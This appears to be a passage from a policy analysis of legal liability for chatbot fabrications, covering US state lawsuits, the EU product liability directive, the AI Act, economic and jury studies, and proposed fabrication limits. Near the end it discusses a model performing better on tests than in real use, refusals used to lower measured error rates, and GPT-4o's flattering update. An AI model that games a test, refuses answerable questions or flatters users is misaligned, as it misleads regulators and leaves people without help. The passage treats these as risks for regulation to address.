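On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In its complaint, the state calls ChatGPT a dangerous product and alleges that it contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Florida wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, and the penalties could total billions of dollars. The legal theory resembles a private defect claim, but a state can seek to protect the public without waiting for each victim to sue.

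Pennsylvania's May 2026 suit against Character.AI is closer to the deception cases against Pieces and Workado. The state alleges that the company's chatbots posed as licensed medical professionals and that one made up a licence number. Officials can check a licence number as easily as a lawyer can look up a citation. They do not need to know how often the chatbots made such claims, because a single false claim to hold a medical licence may break the state's law. A state could bring a similar deception claim against OpenAI if the company had made specific promises about safety or accuracy, but it would be harder to base one on answers that come with a warning.

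### Error rates in court so far

No court appears to have used an error rate to decide a case about a chatbot's answers. The Hangzhou court came closest when it required average reliability, but it judged the developer by its safeguards. Cason judged OpenAI by its efforts. Adams had a count of users from an unreliable source, but used it only to decide that somebody other than Starbuck had probably seen the statements.

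This is partly because of the kind of claim. In a defamation case, a company whose chatbot is right 999,999 times out of a million may have to pay for the one wrong answer if it knew that answer was false, while a company with a high error rate may owe nothing to a person it has not harmed. The Florida court excluded claims about what the characters said. The remaining claims concerned features such as age checks, which have no error rate in the relevant sense.

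Claimants have also had little access to the evidence. Walters could have tested ChatGPT himself, but only OpenAI knew how it had performed in the company's own tests and how many people had received similar answers. A claimant whose case survives an early motion has the right to request such records. Google's logs, if it has kept them, could show how many people asked its AI about Starbuck before and after his letters, and how many of the answers were false. Those counts would replace the figure the chatbot gave with a real error rate and show whether the letters changed it.

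## European law: software as a product from 9 December 2026

American claimants still have to argue that a chatbot is a product. In the European Union (EU), *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces the 1985 directive applied in the *Boston Scientific* ruling on pacemakers. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software and gives injured people better access to evidence. But it does not cover most of the harms that fabrications usually cause, and it is unclear whether a false answer can make a chatbot defective.

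### What counts as a product, and from when

The directive's definition of a product covers all movable things and expressly includes software. Software counts whether it runs on the user's device or on the company's servers, and whether or not the user pays for it. A company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A European court therefore could not dismiss a claim by classing generative AI as a service, as the Hangzhou court did.

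The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a hobbyist's free, open-source language model into a paid medical app and a defect in the model injures someone, the company is liable under the directive and the hobbyist is not.

The original text of Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applied the new rules to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026" and kept the old rules for products placed on the market before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap by applying the new rules to products placed on the market after 8 December.

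Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a later modification or update may bring one of them under the new directive. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also change or increase the danger. Replacing the model behind a chatbot might qualify, especially if the new model could do riskier things than the old one, but correcting a few wrong answers would not.

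### The safety people are entitled to expect

The directive keeps the 1985 test of the safety people are entitled to expect, and adds any safety that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, and it contains no failure rate. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and several of those listed in the directive matter for AI:

- **Presentation.** Warnings count, but they cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Disclaimers like those that helped OpenAI against Mark Walters would carry less weight.
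- **Foreseeable use.** This includes predictable misuse, such as a lapse of concentration.
- **Learning after sale.** A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.
- **Safety rules and recalls.** A court must take a recall into account, but a recall does not create a presumption that the product was defective.

The directive also changes the date at which courts judge a product. In the British metal hip case, the court used the date the hip entered the market. Under the new directive, if the manufacturer keeps control of a product after launch, courts use the date that control ends. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers never gives up control, so a court could judge an answer from 2029 by the expectations of 2029. A better product on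 the market is still not enough to prove a defect, so a chatbot would not be defective merely because a rival was more accurate.

### Access to evidence

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The patient who ended up in hospital after a chatbot wrongly said that two medicines were safe to take together could use a saved conversation and medical records to support the claim. If the patient shows that the claim is plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

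The developer may even have to create a document by compiling or classifying evidence it already holds. A court could arguably order the developer to count how many of its stored answers about drug interactions were wrong, which would produce an error rate. An order to run new tests would be harder to justify, because the results would not yet exist.

Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes the disclosure rules as a significant change for countries where courts have traditionally given claimants little access to a company's files. The directive also lets claimants rely on presumptions, which the company can try to rebut.

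| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | The developer withholds its tests of medical answers |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | A diagnostic system is less accurate than the law requires |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use | A defect | A dosing app multiplies every dose by 1,000 |
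| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the harm | The app's overdoses cause a typical poisoning |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Nobody can explain why the model gave the answer |

The last presumption could help claimants in AI cases most. The directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, list machine learning as a possible source of excessive difficulty. A claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes the claim hard to prove.

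"Likely" has no numerical definition, but the recitals contrast it with the high degree of probability that many national courts normally require. Suppose the patient's expert shows that a missing safeguard would have prevented two-thirds of such errors. That might not satisfy a court that required near certainty, but it should be enough to make the causal link likely.

The presumption about obvious malfunctions is less promising. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. A fabricated answer usually reads like a correct one, although it may be easy to show afterwards that it was false.

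### Updates and undiscoverable defects

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They cannot use this defence if the defect was caused by software under their control, including an update, or by the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a company may have to pay for harm caused by a missing one.

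It is debatable whether this covers an update that would reduce fabrications. The recitals mainly discuss security flaws, which can make a product more dangerous as attackers learn to exploit them. A chatbot that fabricates as often as it did at launch has not become less safe, though people may by then be entitled to expect more of it. A company is not liable for a missing security update if it cannot control whether the update is installed, which could matter for models like Google's Gemma that developers have downloaded to their own computers.

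The state-of-the-art defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The company's own ignorance is irrelevant. The defence does not fit fabrication well, because everyone in the industry knows that language models fabricate. It covers only defects that nobody could discover, so a developer could not rely on it by arguing that nobody knows how to stop fabrication. Comment k, the American rule on unavoidable dangers, is more favourable to developers on this point.

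### The harms it leaves out

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work.

Compensation covers financial losses resulting from these harms, such as wages lost during a hospital stay, but not purely financial loss. A lawyer fined for citing an invented case could not claim, and neither could a builder whose software miscalculated a bid. Someone could claim if an AI agent irretrievably deleted their family photographs.

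Reputational harm is not on the list either, so a false accusation like the one against Walters would not by itself support a claim. Someone who developed diagnosed depression because of such an accusation might try to claim for psychological injury.

Where the directive applies, a company cannot use its terms of service to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person. A court can reduce the compensation if the user was also at fault, for example by ignoring a clear warning.

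People with other losses have to rely on contract law or national rules about fault. In 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It might have helped some of these people because it was not limited to physical injury and property damage. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

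### Twenty-seven national laws

A directive takes effect through national legislation, which all 27 member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. Around August, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt their laws in the autumn.

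In a country that misses the deadline, claimants generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. They must sue under the existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows.

The national laws will also differ somewhat, although the directive generally forbids stricter or weaker rules. Finland does not recognise the state-of-the-art defence, as the directive permits. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which the directive does not clearly permit. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences may encourage claimants to sue in whichever country suits them best.

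### The horseradish case

On the last day of 2016 an Austrian newspaper, the *Kronen-Zeitung*, published a column recommending grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column gave the treatment time as two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, according to reuschlaw's *Advocate General at the ECJ*. Austria's Supreme Court asked the EU's highest court whether the newspaper was a defective product under the 1985 directive.

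In its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a newspaper containing inaccurate health advice was not a defective product, so neither the publisher nor the printer was strictly liable. The court classed health advice as a service. 2TG's *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021) adds that the court also considered whether bad advice could make the newspaper itself defective, and decided that a defect must lie in the product's inherent characteristics. *Newspaper Advice that Causes Damage Is Not Covered* quotes the court's description of the advice as "unrelated to the printed newspaper", which was only its medium. The Ninth Circuit had reasoned in much the same way about the mushroom guide.

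The new directive keeps this distinction. Its recitals state that information is not a product and that liability should not extend to the content of digital files such as e-books. So if a chatbot gives the same wrong advice about horseradish, the court will have to decide whether the user received bad information or the software malfunctioned.

### Information or malfunction

The developer argues that the user was hurt by reading a false sentence and acting on it, exactly as in *Krone*. It would be odd if the reader's right to compensation depended on whether a person or a machine wrote the sentence. The directive also makes an exception for one kind of digital file, the kind that controls a machine such as a 3D printer, but not for text that a person reads. This suggests that its drafters meant to leave such text out.

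The user would reply that a newspaper does not write its own articles, whereas a chatbot's software generates its answers. Whether an answer is true depends partly on how the developer trained the model and whether the model declines to answer when uncertain. Those are inherent characteristics of the product, unlike a columnist's mistake in a newspaper. The directive names AI systems as products, and the EU's definition of an AI system includes software that generates content and recommendations. If nothing a chatbot writes could count as a malfunction, strict liability would cover very little of what chatbots do.

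Other parts of the directive support the user. The recitals treat a continuous supply of traffic data as a component of a navigation system, even though traffic data is information. They also mention smoke alarms, which protect people only by warning them. A developer could answer that these products have one narrow purpose, while a general-purpose chatbot, like a newspaper, covers almost any subject. This distinction is fair, but it would not help the maker of an app sold specifically to check drug interactions.

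The user has the better argument when the software itself introduced the error. It is weaker when the software accurately repeated someone else's mistake. The horseradish advice could fall on either side:

| Where "two to five hours" comes from | Probable classification |
|---|---|
| A columnist's error, printed in a newspaper | Information, as in *Krone* |
| The same column in an e-book | Information, under the new recitals |
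| A chatbot that accurately quotes the column | Probably information |
| A chatbot that answers without any source | Probably a malfunction, but open to dispute |
| A chatbot that changes "minutes" to "hours" in summarising a correct article | A malfunction, and the user's strongest case |

No court has decided this under the new directive, because it does not yet apply. The Court of Justice will probably have to give the final answer.

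Even if a false answer is a malfunction, the user has to show that the chatbot was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. One wrong answer may not prove that, because most people know that chatbots make mistakes. Evidence that comparable chatbots gave dangerous advice a tenth as often would help the user considerably, although the directive does not specify how large the difference in error rates must be.

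### Recall under the AI Act

Recall powers come from a separate law, the AI Act of 2024, which lets European authorities remove an AI system from the market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. "Recall" is narrower in the Act than in American vehicle law. It means getting a system back from the organisations using it, taking it out of service or disabling it. "Withdrawal" means stopping further supply. A software update like Waymo's would count as "corrective action" instead.

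The Act's accuracy rules apply only to high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or forms part of certain medical devices. A legal research tool made for judges can be high-risk, but one made for law firms generally is not. A high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and its provider must state in the instructions what that level is and how the provider measured it. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks, but the Act sets no numerical accuracy level.

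These rules were due to take effect from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

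The Act gives different people the power to act in different circumstances.

| Who acts | What triggers action | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Reason to think the system breaks the Act | Correction, withdrawal, disabling or recall |
| National authority | A finding that a risky system breaks the Act | An order to correct, withdraw or recall it |
| AI Office, part of the Commission | A finding that a chatbot built on its developer's own model breaks the Act | An order to comply, withdrawal or recall, and fines |
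| Commission, for general-purpose models | A breach of the rules for models, or serious concern about a systemic risk | A request to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

None of these triggers is a numerical error rate. National authorities can also act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people.

The AI Office's role matters most for products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which run on their developers' own models. The 2026 amendments let the Office inspect a company, demand access to its systems and accept binding promises instead of issuing an order. But the accuracy rules do not apply to most ordinary chatbots, because they are usually not high-risk. Their main duties are to tell users that they are dealing with an AI and to mark generated content. A chatbot that often fabricates information could meet both duties. It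 is unclear whether the Office could recall such a chatbot for giving dangerous advice.

The rules for the underlying models do not fill this gap. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The rules require documentation and, for the most capable models, work to reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale threats to public health or security. Everyday fabrications would rarely reach that level.

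For high-risk systems, the accuracy that a company must declare could work like a manufacturer's specification. Suppose a company declares that its diagnostic software makes one serious error in 10,000 reports, and tests later find one in 1,000. Its instructions would be wrong, which breaks the Act even if one in 1,000 would have been an appropriate rate. An injured patient could then ask a court to presume that the software was defective because it broke a mandatory safety rule. Companies will therefore have a reason to declare cautious figures, but if the declared error rate is too high, a regulator may conclude that the software is not accurate enough to sell.

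## Whether fabrication rates should face a legal limit

Neither European nor American law sets a numerical limit on how often a chatbot may fabricate. Scholars and legislators mostly argue about whether a developer should have to pay for harmful fabrications even if it was careful. A tolerable rate is unnecessary if developers must pay for every harmful fabrication, but if they must pay only when they were careless or their product was defective, somebody has to decide how many fabrications an acceptable product may produce.

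### Strict liability, negligence and a middle course

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The hearing was about AI agents that break into computers, but the usual arguments for strict liability also apply to fabrication. Developers know that their models fabricate, can measure how often they do so on a given task, and can spread the cost of injuries over millions of customers. Bottlers are in the same position, and they are strictly liable for bottles that burst. Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court would never notice, such as more careful selection of training data.

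Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk. They reduce a language model to a single simplified version of the mechanism that weighs earlier words when choosing the next one. In their example, the model produces six passages of sound legal reasoning and then invents a case, at a point they can calculate. Their example is weak evidence about commercial chatbots, which are far more complicated, but developers' own test results already show that fabrication is foreseeable. It is more useful as a warning about spot checks, because a lawyer who finds the first few passages accurate may stop checking just before the invented case.

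Supporters of negligence liability reply that no known method removes fabrication from a general-purpose chatbot, and that people use chatbots for too many purposes for one standard to suit them all. The Hangzhou court relied on similar reasoning. Strict liability could also discourage useful products, because a developer would pay for all the harm its chatbot does but collect only part of the benefit. Herbosch considers this one of the few ways in which AI differs from traditional products. Users who expect compensation may also take less care.

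The variety of uses for AI is a good argument against a single limit on fabrication rates, but not against separate limits for drug doses and film trivia. The argument that some errors are unavoidable is weaker, since bottlers are not excused for unavoidable defects either.

A middle course would define a defect as a malfunction that frustrates users' expectations. This responds to a problem with the Third Restatement, which treats a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended. That definition suits an air bag, because its maker specifies exactly when it should inflate. AI developers often specify a result instead, such as "never invent a citation". Every invented citation departs from that intended design, so the developer could be strictly liable even if its safeguard usually worked. A developer that had never tried to prevent invented citations might escape liability,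 which would discourage companies from adding safeguards.

Under the middle course, a court would ask whether the chatbot was more dangerous than its users expected. Adequately warned users do not expect perfection, so one fabrication would not prove a defect. Supporters say this approach restores the original meaning of section 402A, the 1965 rule on strict liability.

A lot would depend on what counts as an adequate warning. If "this chatbot can make mistakes" is enough, users are entitled to expect very little, and almost nothing would count as a defect. A warning that about one in 5,000 of the doses it states is wrong would tell users more, and a court could compare it with the chatbot's actual record. The middle course would therefore work best if developers published fabrication rates for particular uses. That approach is harder to apply when the injured person never saw the warning,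 such as a patient whose doctor relied on the chatbot.

### When users should check the answers

Liability also affects how carefully users check what a chatbot tells them. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, analyse this with an economic model. A user, such as a doctor or an engineer, must decide whether to do something that is profitable but may harm other people. An AI system recommends for or against it. If the system is working reliably, the recommendation is correct. If it is hallucinating, the recommendation is no better than a coin toss. A system that is reliable with probability *p* is therefore right with probability

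*p* + (1 − *p*)/2 = (1 + *p*)/2

The user can pay to check the recommendation. A check catches some hallucinations and never rejects a reliable recommendation. The developer can pay to make the system more reliable, but buyers cannot see whether it has done so. If things go wrong, the user's reputation suffers, no matter who pays compensation.

Suppose an engineer would earn $10,000 from using an unusual design. Without advice, the design has an even chance of being unsafe. An unsafe design would do $100,000 of harm to others and cost the engineer $30,000 in lost reputation. The AI recommends the design. It hallucinates 10 percent of the time and a check catches 80 percent of hallucinations, so a check has an 8 percent chance of finding one. If it did, the engineer would be back to even odds and would drop the design.

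If the engineer is liable for the harm, dropping the design avoids an expected loss of

0.5 × $130,000 − $10,000 = $55,000

and the check is worth 8 percent of that, or $4,400. If the developer is liable, the engineer risks only the $30,000 in reputation. Dropping the design then avoids an expected loss of $5,000, and the check is worth $400. The table repeats the calculation for a more reliable system.

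| How often the AI hallucinates | Value of a check to a liable engineer | Value of a check if the developer is liable | Expected cost to a liable developer if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4,400 | $400 | $5,000 |
| 1% | $440 | $40 | $500 |

If a check costs $1,000, the engineer will pay for one only when liable and using the less reliable system. But a developer that is not liable has no reason to improve the system, because buyers will not pay more for an improvement they cannot see. A liable developer would save $4,500 per recommendation by cutting the hallucination rate from 10 to 1 percent.

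In De Chiara and colleagues' model, making users liable gives them the right incentives to check the AI's output and to decide when to use it, but removes the developer's incentive to improve accuracy. User liability is therefore better only when it is critical that users check. Once the technology is accurate enough, checking is no longer worth the effort and the developer should be liable. The best rule may therefore change as AI improves.

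Another option is to make the developer liable unless the user failed to check. This leaves even fewer cases where users alone should be liable, but a court must be able to establish whether the user checked.

Some results are less intuitive. Better technology can make matters worse if it leads users to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. If people become better at catching errors, the developer may invest less in preventing them. Developer liability can reduce the use of AI, because users who care about their reputations know they will be tempted not to check.

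In the model, users understand the risk. Many people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms do not, which strengthens the case for making developers liable for products sold to the general public. Lawyers fit the model better, because they know that chatbots invent cases, and they can look up a citation in a minute. It makes sense to keep lawyers responsible for what they file, as Restrepo and colleagues recommend, even if developers also face a limit.

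### How mock jurors divide the blame

When several people could have prevented an injury, American juries often divide the fault between them in percentages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied how people do this when generative AI is involved. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four scenarios: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. The experiment had three phases:

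1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI system itself.
2. They learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned some of the rules that turn fault into compensation, and divided the fault once more while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

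In the first phase, 36 percent of participants put some of the blame on the AI system. When they could no longer blame the AI, they often shifted that blame to the victim or the user instead of the company. This happened in 27 to 73 percent of the cases in which a participant had blamed the AI, depending on the counting method.

This kind of shift can cost the victim the whole award. Suppose a juror assigns 45 percent of the fault to the company, 25 percent to the AI and 30 percent to the victim, who has lost $100,000. If the AI's share moves to the company, the victim receives $70,000. If it moves to the victim, the victim's share rises to 55 percent, and the award falls to $45,000 in some states. In other states, victims who are at least half to blame receive nothing. Participants who knew about such a threshold rarely changed their answers enough to cross it, and those who did gave other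 reasons.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting the victim collect the full award from any defendant that deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. This would help when blame shifts to a user who has no money, but not when it shifts to the victim.

The experiment is an imperfect guide to real trials. Participants answered alone, without lawyers or other jurors, and the scenarios were written to put the fault near the legal thresholds. The result is still a concern for people harmed by fabrications, because companies routinely tell users to check a chatbot's answers. Jurors might be less inclined to blame the user if they knew the chatbot had exceeded a legal limit on errors.

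### The bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. The bill would treat every AI system as a product in federal liability claims, so courts would no longer have to decide whether a chatbot is a service. It would give claimants four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, and a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous".

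The bill combines the Second and Third Restatements. Someone who sues over a careless design must show that a reasonable alternative existed, as under the Third, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The fourth ground for liability copies the strict liability rule in section 402A of the Second, but the bill does not define "defective" for this ground. A claimant who could not identify a better design might therefore sue on the fourth ground, and judges would have to resolve the old disagreement about what strict liability for a design means.

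Several other provisions matter for fabrication:

- **Harm** includes financial and reputational injury. A lawyer fined over an invented case could try to claim, which the European directive does not allow.
- **Safety rules** can establish a defect. A product that breaks one is automatically defective with respect to the risk the rule addresses, whereas a product that complies may still be defective. If a regulator set a limit on fabrication, exceeding it would be enough.
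- **Design** includes the choice of training data and any unexpected behaviour. This conflicts with Herbosch's suggestion that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect.
- **Terms of service** could not unreasonably limit the developer's liability.

The bill would also apply to injuries that occurred before it became law if the victim sued afterward, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. It does not clearly settle the free speech question. According to its findings, it sets product liability rules "without implicating expressive speech", and a company could use that phrase to argue that the bill does not cover false sentences.

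The bill specifies no error rate, and it has made little progress. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as "Introduced" in late August 2026. An Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), has similar rules on design, warnings and broken promises.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed in autumn 2026, is narrower. It would amend the federal law against computer hacking so that developers and operators of AI agents face civil and criminal liability. According to a Taiwanese news report, 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026), developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions, which is close to a negligence standard. Roll Call describes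 the standard as "reckless design", which is harder to prove than negligence.

Reports also differ on the proposal's status. Roll Call called it "upcoming" on 1 October, but *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported the same day that the senators had introduced it. As described, the proposal covers only hacking, so it would not help someone harmed by an invented drug dose.

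Other senators were discussing a general duty of care in September, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The draft's exact wording could matter a great deal, because most American product liability law is state law. In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft "CLAIM Act", which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

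### A recall trigger for three uses

To limit fabrication, a legislature or regulator would have to choose what to count, how serious an error must be, what to compare the product with, when the developer must report, and what it must then do. The following example makes those choices for three chatbot uses: drug doses, legal citations and film trivia. The dollar amounts are assumptions.

The Hand formula can supply a starting point. Suppose that one dangerously wrong dose in 50 injures someone and that the average injury costs $500,000. The expected loss is $10,000 per error. If it costs 10 cents to check each dose against an approved database, the check is worth requiring when the chatbot would otherwise make more than one such error in

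$10,000 ÷ $0.10 = 100,000 doses

The same calculation gives very different rates for the other two uses.

| Use | Expected loss per error | Cost of checking one item | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | $10,000 | $0.10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Legal citations | $200 | $0.01 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Film trivia | $0.10 | $0.01 | 1 in 10 |

These figures assume that the check catches every error. A regulator could turn them into the following rules:

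| | Drug doses | Legal citations | Film trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Doses stated | Citations given | Answers about films |
| Error that counts | A dose that could cause serious harm | A case that does not exist, or a name and reference that do not match | Any false statement |
| Comparator | An app that copies doses from an approved database | A research tool that looks up every citation | Rival chatbots |
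| Reporting duty | Within five days of exceeding 1 in 100,000, or of any serious injury | Within 30 days of exceeding 1 in 20,000 | None |
| Remedy | Stop giving unchecked doses and warn everyone who received a wrong one | Look up citations before displaying them and notify affected users | Correct errors in ordinary updates |

Exceeding the limit would oblige the developer to report the problem and either apply the remedy or explain why it should not. It would not automatically prove a defect, because the regulator would still consider the comparator, the severity of the errors and the cost of a fix, much as courts do under *Wheels*. Showing that doctors make more mistakes would not by itself excuse the developer, just as Waymo could not keep passing stopped school buses because human drivers do it too.

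The citation limit would affect existing products immediately. GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57 percent of its citations in tests, about 1,300 times the limit. Even a tenth of that rate in ordinary use would be about 130 times the limit. The developer could comply by looking up each citation before showing it. This would miss real cases that don't support the lawyer's argument, but the rule excludes those errors because a program cannot judge them as reliably as it can check whether a case exists.

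For doses, the regulator would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. A developer could prove with 300,000 error-free doses that it met the limit. To prove with similar confidence that a developer had broken it, a regulator would need to find at least seven errors in a sample of that size, because a chatbot exactly at the limit would produce seven or more only about 3 percent of the time. Finding one to six errors would prove neither. The patients in the metal hip case lost because they lacked this kind of proof. Putting the burden on the developer would be reasonable for doses, since the developer has the records and the errors can kill.

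### Gaming and refusals

A developer could lower its measured rate without making its chatbot safer. Suppose a chatbot invents one citation in 2,000. If the chatbot added nine famous but irrelevant cases after every citation, its rate would fall to one in 20,000, which would meet the limit. The regulator can prevent this by also counting the answers that contain an invented case, because padding does not reduce that number. For doses, the regulator could measure rarely prescribed drugs separately, so that thousands of correct answers about aspirin do not hide mistakes about rarer drugs.

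A model might also behave better in a test than in ordinary use. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI developer could unintentionally produce a similar result by training a model on questions like those in the test. A random sample of real answers is harder to game, although it would require strict privacy protection because people's questions about medicines reveal their illnesses. The developer should not decide for itself which errors are serious, as Pieces did.

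Refusals are a bigger problem, because a chatbot that refuses every question has a fabrication rate of zero. Suppose a million people ask about doses. One chatbot answers them all and makes 20 dangerous errors, or one in 50,000, which exceeds the limit. A more cautious chatbot refuses 300,000 of the questions and makes five dangerous errors in the other 700,000, or one in 140,000, which is within the limit. If one in 10,000 of the people it refused then guesses a dangerous dose, that adds 30 errors, so the cautious chatbot leads to 35 dangerous doses instead of 20.

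The rule therefore needs a second measure, the share of reasonable questions that the chatbot declines. A refusal should count against the developer if the approved database contains the answer, but not if the safe dose depends on an examination or a blood test. The regulator can ignore refusals to answer film trivia, because they harm nobody.

### Updates and the GPT-4o rollback

A developer that often updates its model has to retest each new version. Running 300,000 stored questions through the new version before release is better than trying it on a few users first, which is a slow way to find rare errors. If a chatbot states ten million doses a month, a trial on 1 percent of its users would produce only 100,000 a month, so collecting 300,000 would take three months. Stored questions may miss errors that appear only in long conversations, so the developer would also have to sample answers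 after release. The limit should apply to the service as a whole, so that the previous month's errors still count after an update.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows what withdrawing a released version involves. In late April 2025 the company updated the model, then the default in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. The fault was not fabrication, but OpenAI would have to take similar steps to withdraw a version that gave wrong doses.

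According to OpenAI, it finished releasing the update on 25 April. It changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version the next day. The full rollback took about 24 hours, partly because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers had thought its behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

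A rollback is much faster than a vehicle recall, and users do not have to do anything. But the developer needs an earlier version that is safe enough to restore. If the old version also gives too many wrong doses, the developer has to switch off that use until it has a better one. A rollback also does not correct answers people have already received. Someone who wrote down a wrong dose on Saturday may still be following it after the developer restores the old model on Monday, so the remedy in the table includes a warning to each affected user. The developer could send these warnings only if it had kept the relevant conversations and could search them.

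Withdrawing a whole model can also upset people who rely on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected, and within days the company restored the older model for paying customers. A regulator could reduce this problem by ordering a developer to disable only the dangerous use, such as dosing advice from a chatbot that gives wrong doses.

### Open-weight models

A rollback works only while the developer controls the model. It does not affect copies of open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma, that people have downloaded to their own computers. 葉 notes that users can also remove a model's safety restrictions.

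The trigger could instead apply to whoever offers the model for a particular use. If a company builds a dosing app on an open-weight model, it can count the doses, report the errors and switch the app off. The U.S. Senate bill takes a similar approach to compensation. The company behind the app would have to pay in the developer's place if the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then try to recover the money from the developer. The app company would also be liable as a developer if it had substantially modified the model. This would give app companies a reason to choose models from developers that can fix faults and pay for them.

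Neither measure helps someone who runs an open-weight model at home and asks it for a drug dose, because nobody counts the answers or can warn the user. The developer's best chance to prevent such errors is before release, so it should have to test the model more thoroughly than one it can still correct after release. It could also train the model to refer people who ask about doses to an approved database. Users could remove this safeguard, but it would protect those who don't modify the model.
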